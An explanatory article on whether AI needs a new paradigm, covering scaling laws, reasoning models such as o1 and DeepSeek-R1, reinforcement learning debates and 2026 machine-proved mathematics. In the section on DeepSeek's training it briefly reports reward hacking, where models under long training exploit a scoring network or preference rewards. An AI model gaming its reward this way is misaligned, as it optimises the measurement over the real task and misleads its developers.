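# The next paradigm in AI, and whether new approaches would speed up science and productivity

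## What a paradigm is in AI, and what the next one is supposed to deliver

A paradigm in artificial intelligence is the shared method developers use to build the leading systems. The current one is based on the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Companies train transformers on very large collections of text, train them further on tasks with checkable answers, and offer the results as chatbots, coding assistants and research tools. Researchers disagree about whether scaling up this method with more computing power can greatly speed up science and raise productivity, or whether that will take a different method. Investors have backed both views. The publication Transformer reported in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 overview of the alternatives, that three young companies pursuing other methods had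 each raised $1 billion or more. It also found little hard evidence that scaling would stop working any time soon.

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" to mean a past achievement that gives a scientific community its problems and its standards for a good answer. Researchers work within the paradigm until they accumulate results that do not fit it. The community may then switch to a rival with different problems and standards. AI researchers use the word more loosely, for almost any large change in how they build systems.

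### The current recipe

A large language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which begins with an operation called attention. For each token, the network computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of that token and the ones before it, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions into the token's vector. Attention lets the vector for "it" pick up information from "cat" in "the cat slept through the storm because it was tired". A small network then reworks each vector separately, and the next layer repeats both operations. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token.

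A model's adjustable numbers are called parameters, or weights. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes one fairly small model with 6.8 billion parameters in 40 layers. Each layer has 28 attention operations that run in parallel, and each token's vector has 3,584 numbers.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of setting the weights, which start out random. The training program shows the network a passage and checks what probability the network gave to the token that came next. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right token. The program then computes a loss, the negative logarithm of that probability. The loss is 0.69 if the right token got a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it got one in a hundred. Gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process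 repeats over an enormous body of text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained their best-known model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They drew 45% of the mixture from one web collection, 30% from books, and the rest from news, code, Wikipedia and a second web collection.

Reinforcement learning comes next. At first, people rated the model's answers, and training pushed the model towards the kind they liked. Developers now increasingly rely on verifiable rewards, which a program can compute. The model attempts a coding problem or a proof, the program checks the attempt, and training makes successful attempts more likely. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on November 25, 2025, the OpenAI co-founder explained that the model may take thousands or even hundreds of thousands of steps before it produces a solution, and that the one score at the end serves as the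 training signal for every step. The model learns nothing from an attempt until it finishes, so the method uses a lot of computation for the amount learned. It has nonetheless turned chatbots into reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer.

Those chains are the main form of test-time compute, the computation a model does while answering. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. Answering requires only the two for prediction, so a model with 70 billion parameters performs about 140 billion operations for each token it writes. A chain of 10,000 tokens takes roughly a thousand times as much computation as a ten-token reply from the same model.

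Once training ends, developers freeze the weights. The model can still use whatever is in its current conversation, and other software can save notes for it in files. But nothing it works out during a conversation changes the weights unless the developer trains it again and releases a new version.

### What a scaling law predicts

Developers keep spending on larger models partly because the return from pretraining is predictable. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to the final loss:

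L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because nobody can foresee every word that a person will write. The second term is the penalty for having a network of limited size, and the third is the penalty for training it on limited data. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For a model of Chinchilla's size, and for one with ten times more of everything, the formula yields these values:

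| Model | Floor (E) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | 1.69 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

Total training computation is about 6 × N × D, so the second model needs a hundred times as much as the first. Its loss is only 6% lower, but the avoidable part of the loss, the part above the floor, falls by about half, from 0.25 to 0.12. On average, the smaller model's uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among seven equally likely tokens, and the larger model's to a choice among six.

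These constants are out of date. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published figure and refitted the formula. They got a floor of 1.82 and a steeper improvement with data (an exponent of 0.37). With their constants, the two losses in the example are about 1.97 and 1.89. The original team confirmed that its constants were off because a setting in its fitting software had stopped the search for the best values too early. Rounding in the published numbers added to the error.

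The constants also vary with the training text. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports a floor of 1.37 and a model-size exponent of 0.47 for the same formula on a dataset called Cosmopedia. Changing the form of the formula can improve its predictions too. On one collection of training runs, a revised version in *Skaling* (2026) had about a third of the Chinchilla formula's error when extrapolating to larger models, although the two nearly tied at the farthest extrapolation.

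A low loss shows that a model predicts text well on average, but researchers have to measure its abilities separately. Before Chinchilla, DeepMind had trained Gopher, a model four times larger, on about a fifth as much text with a similar computing budget. The 2022 formula gives Gopher a loss of about 1.99, only 0.05 or so above Chinchilla's. Yet Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. Researchers could not have predicted that gain from the loss curve. The loss is also averaged over every token, and most tokens are routine, while a proof may depend on a few. The formula covers only pretraining, so it doesn't predict what reinforcement learning or longer reasoning will add. Its minimum loss represents the best possible imitation of existing text, which doesn't contain new theorems, so that minimum doesn't set a limit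 on intelligence.

The formula does help specify what a better method would have to achieve. With the 2022 exponent for data, halving the data penalty takes about twelve times as much text. With an exponent of one half, it would take four times as much. Hoffmann and colleagues urged later researchers to raise the exponents for this reason. A method that only lowers A or B cuts the corresponding penalty by the same proportion at every scale, whereas one that raises an exponent gives a larger advantage as models grow.

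The Chinchilla study also shows that apparent limits can turn out to be mistakes. Earlier work had advised developers with ten times the computation to make the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in equal proportion, and that the largest models of the day had been trained on far too little text. Using the same computation differently brought a large improvement within the existing recipe. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as 20 tokens per parameter, but notes that this is optimal only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use may do better with a smaller model trained on more text, because each answer then costs less to produce.

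### What people mean by a new paradigm

People use "the next paradigm" to mean at least four separate changes. One is a new network design that replaces the transformer or changes it substantially, but can keep the same data and rewards. According to the publication Transformer, OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 transformer paper, to study new designs.

Another is a new training signal. Developers change what counts as success but may keep the same network. Verifiable rewards were one such change. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, wants to go much further and have systems learn from their own trial and error without imitating human data.

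If models learned after deployment, their weights would no longer be frozen. A system that could keep improving in use without losing what it already knew might use a transformer or another architecture.

The fourth change is in how research is organised. In closed-loop research, an AI system proposes an experiment, has a laboratory run it, and chooses the next one based on the result. AI systems might also do the research that produces better AI. Either could speed up science with models built as they are today, in which case it would be wrong to credit the gain to a new kind of model.

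Proposals often mix these. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, combines a design that predicts compressed descriptions of a scene, instead of words or pixels, with learning from the results of actions. Transformer treats these as two ideas that could succeed or fail separately. If such a system did well, researchers would need further experiments to find out which part was responsible. Few of these changes would qualify as new paradigms by Kuhn's stricter standard. A form of attention that needs less computation would not, but the move from hand-written rules to trained networks does, because it changed what researchers regarded as a solution.

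### The main positions

Sutskever, who now runs his own company, summed up the sceptical case in the November 2025 interview. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said it is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". His reasons were that the supply of text for pretraining is finite and that models generalise dramatically worse than people do. He said a hundred times more scale would certainly make a difference, but doubted that it would transform everything. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling would keep delivering improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing.

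LeCun goes further. Before leaving Meta in 2025, he said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling ..." By July 2026 he was calling language models a dead end, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), which covered his appearance at a Paris conference. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) summarises Korean press reports of the argument he made in Seoul that October. A teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, he argued, but no company has yet built a car that can drive itself everywhere. He granted that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, which he described as predictable sequences, but said that most information about the physical world is much harder to predict. If he is right, the present approach could lead to major discoveries in mathematics and still be of little use for a robot in a laboratory.

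Demis Hassabis, co-founder and now chair of Google DeepMind, holds a view between the camps. In a podcast interview that Transformer quoted in 2026, he said that existing techniques, with some innovation, might scale up to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across all mental tasks). He put the chance that "one or two big ideas" are missing at roughly 50%. He told Big Technology that known techniques had plenty of room to improve, but he leaned towards thinking that one or two more breakthroughs would be needed. Still, 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) reported in October that he expected AGI by 2028 or 2029, with several technical limits left to overcome.

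The most confident forecast came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at an Amazon Web Services conference in Las Vegas on December 1, 2026. He said the company's next class of models, which it had not yet released, would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe and would discover new science, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026).

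These views conflict less than they sound, because Sutskever expects scaling to keep bringing improvements and Altman did not promise that the next models would learn as efficiently as a child. All four have money or reputation at stake, Sutskever and LeCun through companies betting on new methods, and Altman and Hassabis through companies with large investments in the current paradigm.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sampled opinion more widely for its Presidential Panel report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). The panel's 24 experienced researchers examined 17 topics between summer 2024 and spring 2025 and also ran a survey (The Decoder). Asked how likely it was that scaling up current AI approaches would yield AGI, 76% of the 475 respondents chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Of those surveyed, 67% were academics and 19% worked in companies, according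 to van der Weij.

The figure is weaker evidence than its frequent repetition implies. The question covered all current approaches, and respondents had to decide what to include, though TechSpot presented the result as a verdict on adding computing power and data to current models. Someone who expected reinforcement learning to change a great deal could have counted that as scaling or as something new. The people who train the largest models were probably a small part of the sample. The answers also predate the systems of 2026, and they concern AGI, whereas a model might find useful drugs without ever reaching AGI. The panel's list of shortcomings is more helpful here because a proposed successor can try to fix each one. It includes long-term planning, continual learning, memory for particular episodes, causal reasoning and dealing with the physical world.

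### The argument, step by step

Behind most calls for a new paradigm lies an argument with three steps:

1. The current recipe has a limit that more computation, data and ordinary refinement will not remove.
2. A particular alternative removes that limit.
3. Removing it brings large gains in science and productivity.

Many advocates argue hard for the first step and take the third for granted. McDowell (2026) reports that Hassabis's original business plan for DeepMind, which he described to investors in 2010, went straight from solving intelligence to using it to solve everything else.

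Each step needs its own kind of evidence. For the first, a failure in today's models is weak evidence unless it persists as models improve. The undertrained models of 2021 also had failures that a better use of the same budget reduced. A high price also differs from a barrier, though it may have the same effect on a company. The second step requires comparing the new method with the best current one, given similar data and computation, because a demonstration of the new method alone leaves open whether the old one would have done as well. The comparison of Chinchilla with Gopher was fair in this way.

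The third step depends on what is holding science and the economy back. Sutskever told Patel that models do very well on hard tests while their economic impact seems to lag dramatically. He suspects that developers, without quite meaning to, choose reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the tests, and that the resulting skill does not carry over to other work. If so, a method that generalises better should close the gap. But the lag could also come from firms that are slow to reorganise, or from experiments and clinical trials that take years however good the hypothesis is, in which case a new paradigm would face the same delays.

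To test the third step, we need to define the two kinds of gain. Here, a result counts as a discovery if nobody had published it before, a check independent of the system confirms it, and a record shows that the system contributed a decisive idea or step. The check may be a formal proof, a replicated experiment or, for a medicine, a trial in patients.

This bar is lower than the one Hassabis has proposed. A new proof of an old conjecture would count as a discovery here, even though a person posed the question. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes Hassabis's "Einstein test", in which developers would give a system only the scientific knowledge from before 1901 and see whether it could arrive at Einstein's 1905 results, including special relativity. Passing would be strong evidence of originality. But the surviving text from that period is much smaller than a modern training set, so a failure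 might show only that the system needs a lot of data.

A productivity gain is more output of the same quality from the same inputs. At the level of a task or a firm, that means comparing people who use the system with similar people who do not, and counting the time they spend checking its work and the price of the computation. More lines of code or more papers do not count by themselves. For a whole economy, the usual measure is total factor productivity, the part of growth left over after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour:

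productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

Suppose output grows by 3%, capital by 6% and hours worked by 0.75%, and capital receives a third of income. Capital then accounts for 2 points of the growth and labour for half a point, which leaves half a point for total factor productivity. Data centres count as capital, so building many of them can raise a country's output without raising its total factor productivity.

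## Reasoning models, the most recent change of method

OpenAI announced the first prominent reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed method for building one in January 2025. Other developers soon trained their models in much the same way. The history of this change already includes the first plan, the results, and the second thoughts of the person who led the work.

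### From the 2019 plan to o1

In late 2024 some researchers began to say openly that pretraining was yielding smaller gains with each increase in scale. Sutskever told Reuters that November that the gains had plateaued. In December he told the NeurIPS conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on. Altman answered the doubters by posting "there is no wall". The two positions can be reconciled, because the scaling law itself predicts shrinking gains. In the earlier example, a hundred times more computation only halved the avoidable part of the loss. A developer's models could improve exactly as the law predicts, and the next step could still be too expensive.

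OpenAI had planned to use reinforcement learning long before this worry surfaced. Jerry Tworek, who led the work on its reasoning models, described the plan in an interview published by 许, *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年*. In early 2019, more than five years before OpenAI released a reasoning model, Sutskever told the staff that they should train a huge generative model on all the data they could get, and then train it with reinforcement learning. Tworek started thinking about how to do this while GPT-3 was still in training, and the first version of the programming model Codex came out of such experiments. For years the gains were small. When one attempt showed promise, Jakub Pachocki, now the company's chief scientist, gave the team more processors, and the team increased the scale of the training by several orders of magnitude.

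OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), compared o1 with GPT-4o, the company's main model at the time. On AIME, an exam for the strongest US high-school math students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 problems on average (an appendix gives 9%). With one answer per problem, o1 solved 74%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised that to 83%, and picking from 1,000 answers with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. In simulated programming contests, GPT-4o placed at the 11th percentile of human competitors and o1 at the 89th.

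Accuracy on AIME rose smoothly with both the amount of reinforcement learning and the time the model spent on each problem, so developers now had two more things to scale. Human raters strongly preferred an early version of o1 for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but did not prefer it for some language tasks. OpenAI didn't publish its training algorithm, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons.

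### How reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards works

DeepSeek's account is much fuller. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a pretrained transformer with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. They first trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without any human-written solutions to imitate. The training repeats this cycle:

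1. The training program picks questions that it can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a coding problem with a set of tests.
2. The model writes several answers to each question. DeepSeek used 16. The model picks each token partly at random, so the answers differ.
3. The program gives each answer a reward for being correct and another for following the required layout, in which the working comes first and the answer after it. It doesn't grade the working.
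4. The program compares each answer with the others in its group and computes a number called the advantage.
5. Gradient descent makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely. The updated model then goes on to new questions.

The advantage of an answer is

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. If only one of the eight were right, its advantage would be +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the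 mean, and the model learns nothing from that question.

DeepSeek's researchers had published this algorithm, group relative policy optimization, in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how well the model should be doing. DeepSeek's algorithm uses the group average instead, so it doesn't need the second network. Both algorithms limit how much any one update can gain by changing a token's probability, and DeepSeek added a small penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to score answers, because models under long training learn to exploit the scoring network's weaknesses, a behavior researchers call reward hacking.

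### What DeepSeek-R1 achieved

R1-Zero went through 10,400 training steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million attempts. Its AIME score with one answer per problem rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and voting among several answers raised it to 86.7%. Its answers grew much longer, although the training did not reward length. It began to check its own steps and try other approaches, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became common in its reasoning.

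This comparison is cleaner than OpenAI's because R1-Zero had the same network and pretraining before and after reinforcement learning, so the reinforcement learning caused the improvement. GPT-4o and o1 may have differed in ways that OpenAI did not disclose.

R1-Zero's output was also hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. To build R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand example conversations, then ran reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), the model then generated many candidate answers, and DeepSeek mixed the best ones with other material to make about 800,000 training examples. A last round of reinforcement learning added rewards based on human preferences. DeepSeek used those rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model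 began to exploit them when training went on longer.

| Model | AIME 2024, one answer | GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Codeforces rating (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 50.6% | 808 |
| o1 | 74.4% | 77.3% | 1,673 |
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 75.8% | 1,444 |
| R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 2,029 |

The companies ran their own tests, so small differences between o1 and R1 mean little. The extra training stages barely changed R1's mathematics score and lowered its science score, but they greatly improved its programming and general conversation.

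Guo and colleagues attributed the reasoning partly to pretraining. They noted that the pretraining text contained much mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek had not added these answers on purpose. Training on this text enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then pick out the good ones.

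### How fast the method spread

R1 came out four months after o1. *Nemotron-CrossThink* (2025) cites an October 2024 progress report on replicating o1. It also cites Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model that another Chinese company released in the same month as R1. By May 2025 NVIDIA had its own family of reasoning models, which it described in *Llama-Nemotron* (2025). By May 2026 the method had been adapted for advertising, with *AGPO* (2026) describing a variant for judging the relevance of search ads at the Chinese retailer JD.

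The method was easy to copy because it worked on models that companies already had. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 136,000 problems using some 16,000 GPU hours, an amount of computing within reach of many laboratories. Developers could also skip the reinforcement learning and train a smaller model to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. *Llama-Nemotron* reports that this worked very well, but that a model needed large-scale reinforcement learning to outperform its teacher. In January 2026 Tworek complained, as The Decoder reported, that all the major AI companies were developing nearly identical technology. A successor that needs a different network or new kinds of data would probably spread more slowly.

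### Does the training add ability?

A model that gets more answers right may have learned to solve new problems, or it may have become more consistent at problems that it already solved now and then. Researchers try to separate these with a measure called pass@k. They let the model answer each question k times and count the question as solved if at least one answer is right. When a single attempt succeeds with probability p,

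pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, its pass@1 on that problem is 1% and its pass@256 is 92%.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. On a hypothetical test with two problems, a model might solve the first in 10% of its attempts and the second in 1% before training. After training, it might solve the first in 90% and never solve the second. Its average pass@1 would rise from 5.5% to 45%, while its average pass@256 would fall from about 96% to 50%.

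Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained with reinforcement learning, using the same prompts on six sets of problems. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the base models caught up and then passed them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. They saw the same trend in programming and in problems with pictures.

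To check whether the base model was just guessing the right number over hundreds of attempts, Yue and colleagues read its working for the hardest solvable questions in a set of school arithmetic problems. It had solved 25 of them, with at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24. Lucky guesses are very unlikely to pass a full set of programming tests. They also argued that the base model already assigns a high probability to the trained model's solutions, but their evidence comes from just two AIME problems. They concluded that this kind of training makes a model find good solutions more often, but only solutions the base model could already reach. Distillation from R1, by contrast, raised the whole pass@k curve.

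NVIDIA's researchers answered with ProRL, a project in which they trained for much longer on a wider range of tasks. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* credits ProRL with showing that extra training could expand what a model can solve, but adds that the gains shrank after thousands of steps and sometimes reversed. *Scaling Up RL* reports gains of 14.7 percentage points in mathematics and 54.8 in logic puzzles, but those are averages for single attempts, so they can't establish whether the model learned to solve new problems or only became more reliable on ones it could already solve.

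Some of ProRL's developers then helped to check it question by question in *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which gave the models up to 16,384 attempts per question. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised success on the first try from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every question when given 2,048 tries. On a puzzle about counting legs, the trained model scored 28% on the first try, compared with 4% for the starting model, but after 1,024 tries the starting model was ahead, with 40% to the trained model's 30%. Across all the tests, the second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, and failed to solve 175 that the starting model had solved at least once.

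Of the 48 new questions, 39 were outside mathematics. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) is consistent with this. It found that the curves crossed at 64 attempts on AIME, but that training widened the range of logic-grid puzzles the models could solve. Such puzzles are probably rarer in pretraining text. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the results. In its account, reinforcement learning adds ability when pretraining has left room for improvement and the tasks are just beyond what the model can already do.

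Chen, Zheng and colleagues gave the most useful explanation so far in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (June 2026). They pointed out that if a model gets even one answer in eight right on a question, it is almost certain to solve it within 256 attempts. More training on that question can't improve pass@256, but it can still narrow the range of solutions the model tries. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems became solvable for the first time, but more stopped being solvable.

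When the team trained only on questions where all eight answers were wrong, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The standard advantage formula gives such questions no weight, so the team had to use a different signal that penalises the wrong answers. A refined version of this method matched or beat the base model at 256 attempts on all four benchmarks. The largest gain was on AIME 2025, from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is only three of the exam's 30 problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (July 2026) likewise attributes most of its method's advantage to keeping solutions that ordinary training would have erased.

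Other results from 2026 are harder to interpret. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning applied straight to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32, whereas it mostly sharpened models that had already studied worked solutions to the same questions. But Yue and colleagues also started from base models in mathematics, and the curves for their base and trained models often crossed only after 32 attempts. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, November 2026) followed a one-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints. On school arithmetic, pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%, the latter a gain of three problems out of 128. Bangera and Gupta also planted errors in the model's working and tried to detect them from its internal activity. Their success at this hardly changed during training,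 which they take as evidence that the model had not learned to reason differently, though the test covers only arithmetic mistakes.

On balance, the usual form of this training mostly makes existing ability more reliable, but it can add some new ability when developers choose problems for that purpose. Nearly all the evidence comes from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so this may not hold for the largest systems.

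Making existing ability more reliable can make a model much more useful. Suppose a task has 20 steps and every step has to be right. A model that gets each step right half the time will finish about once in a million attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish about 36% of the time. The first model can do the task in principle, but nobody would pay for a million attempts, and without an automatic checker nobody could find the one that worked. Losing rare solutions is still a drawback, especially in research, where an unusual approach may be the one that works and a proof checker can pick it out from thousands of failures.

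### A new paradigm or an extension?

The models o1 and R1 kept the network and pretraining of earlier language models but changed the training signal, which encouraged much longer answers. *Scaling Up RL* calls them a "paradigm shift", though even these changes had precedents. On the day of o1's release, users of the proof checker Lean discussed it in an online chat (van Doorn, Topaz and Rute, 2024, *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"*). Rute thought that o1 closely resembled existing methods for proving theorems, which also combined reinforcement learning with search at the time of answering.

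By Kuhn's standard, reasoning models extended the old paradigm. Researchers kept the same kind of network and many of the same benchmarks, and they considered largely the same problems important. Performance still jumped in a way that many people would have expected only from a new paradigm. This also weakens any argument that slowing returns on pretraining mean a new kind of network is needed, because in 2024 a different way of training the old kind was enough to restart rapid progress.

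### Tworek's verdict

Tworek once called himself something close to a maximalist about reinforcement learning. According to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), he believed it was the last missing piece, and in 2024 he thought AGI might arrive in 2025. By August 2026 he had concluded that reinforcement learning had not led to AGI. He said models kept improving on tests, but the progress did not fully carry over to real work. Like Sutskever, he blames training tasks that resemble the tests, while users bring vaguer problems in combinations that nobody trained for.

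He now thinks models mainly lack the ability to keep learning after release. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*, he says of models that fail at a task, "you get kind of hopeless pretty quickly". He still describes reinforcement learning as a necessary step towards AGI. He has a commercial interest in the argument, since he left OpenAI and co-founded Core Automation, which is looking for a successor to the transformer.

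His complaint matches a limit that DeepSeek acknowledged at the start. Guo and colleagues wrote that the method depends on a reliable reward, which is hard to build for tasks such as writing. R1 was also only slightly better than DeepSeek's previous model at software engineering, because checking each attempt took too long for large-scale training.

Software has since become one of the method's successes. The publication Transformer credits training with verifiable rewards for much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use. Reasoning models have also proved mathematical results that people had sought for decades. Tworek's company relies on AI agents to write code and run experiments, although he finds them poor at proposing good hypotheses. His forecast for AGI was wrong, but the same training has produced discoveries without AGI in mathematics, the field where a program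 can most easily check the answer.

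## Mathematical discoveries of 2026 by language models

Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist whose company joins language models to symbolic rules, doubts that language models alone can produce truly new ideas. He described them to Transformer as "a very, very dense net". More data and parameters make the mesh finer, he said, but small holes always remain. In his account, people keep revising a mental graph of concepts and can add new ones, which may be how our ancestors arrived at numbers and entropy. A trained model can recombine what it has stored, but it can't add new concepts because its weights are fixed.

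This is a better argument than the old complaint that models only repeat their training text, because it allows that recombination can achieve a lot. But it is hard to test, since the next model may solve a problem that earlier ones couldn't, and anyone can say afterwards that recombination was enough to find the solution. The fairest test would use mathematics, which has problems that people had singled out as hard before any model tried them, and ways to check the answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion of AI.

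### Why mathematics suits these systems

Lean is a programming language for proofs. A mathematician or a model writes every definition, statement and step in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. A shared library called Mathlib supplies the standard definitions and theorems. If any step is invalid, the check fails, even if the argument looks convincing to a reader.

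Checking a proof takes very little computation compared with finding it. A developer can let a model try a problem thousands of times and keep only the attempt that passes, whereas a chemist uses up materials and time on every test. The same check can supply the reward in reinforcement learning, so mathematics is a nearly ideal subject for current training methods.

OpenAI took advantage of this on October 6, 2026, when it released a large batch of results at once. In *Open No More*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) put it at 722 manuscripts solving 372 major open problems. He wrote that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given, which implies that OpenAI tried more than 3,700. Most laboratories could not sustain a success rate that low, but these failures use only computation, provided that someone can tell them from the successes.

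In November Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any Lean proof written by AI, which Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem that mathematicians have in mind?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that exact statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

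Software can answer the last three questions. The first needs a person who understands the subject, because a slightly wrong definition can turn a famous problem into a trivial one. A valid Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that an accompanying written proof is sound. According to Torres, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, the Lean proof OpenAI published with its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not match the written proof.

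Some subjects are also awkward to put into Lean. *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow's post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives an example from his field. A proof there may rely on the fact that a computer can combine a few strings of bits quickly. Fortnow thought this too obvious to mention when writing for people, but proving it in Lean for a formal model of a computer is very complicated. He gave this as the reason one of the October results, on whether algorithms with little memory benefit from randomness, had no Lean proof. OpenAI posted a Lean proof of that result before he published the explanation.

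### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The problem called 3-SAT starts with a formula such as

(x or y or not z) and (not x or z or w) and (not y or not z or not w)

Each bracket, or clause, joins three variables or their negations with "or". The task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. Here, setting x and z to true and y to false satisfies all three clauses, whatever w is. Checking one choice of values is quick, but n variables allow 2^n choices, which is about 10^30 for 100 variables.

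Cleverer algorithms avoid trying every choice, but there may be a limit to how fast they can get. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Under this hypothesis, a better algorithm might lower the exponent from n to n/10, so that 100 variables take about a thousand steps, but no algorithm could lower it below cn.

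Refuting the hypothesis required an algorithm that runs in 2^o(n) time, where o(n) is any quantity that becomes a vanishing fraction of n as n grows. The square root of n, for example, is 1% of n when n is 10,000 and 0.1% when n is a million. An algorithm that took 2^√n steps would therefore take fewer steps than one that took 2^(cn) once n was large enough, however small the positive constant c was.

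OpenAI announced such an algorithm on October 26, 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives its running time for a formula with n variables and m clauses:

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

The first factor is a fixed power of the formula's size and matters little. The exponent in the second is n times the fraction log log n / √(log n), multiplied by the constant represented by O. The fraction approaches zero, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but it does so extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms, it is 0.75 when n is 2^64, 0.5 when n is 2^256, and still 0.06 when n is 2^65,536. The algorithm works for clauses of any fixed length and counts solutions as well as deciding whether one exists.

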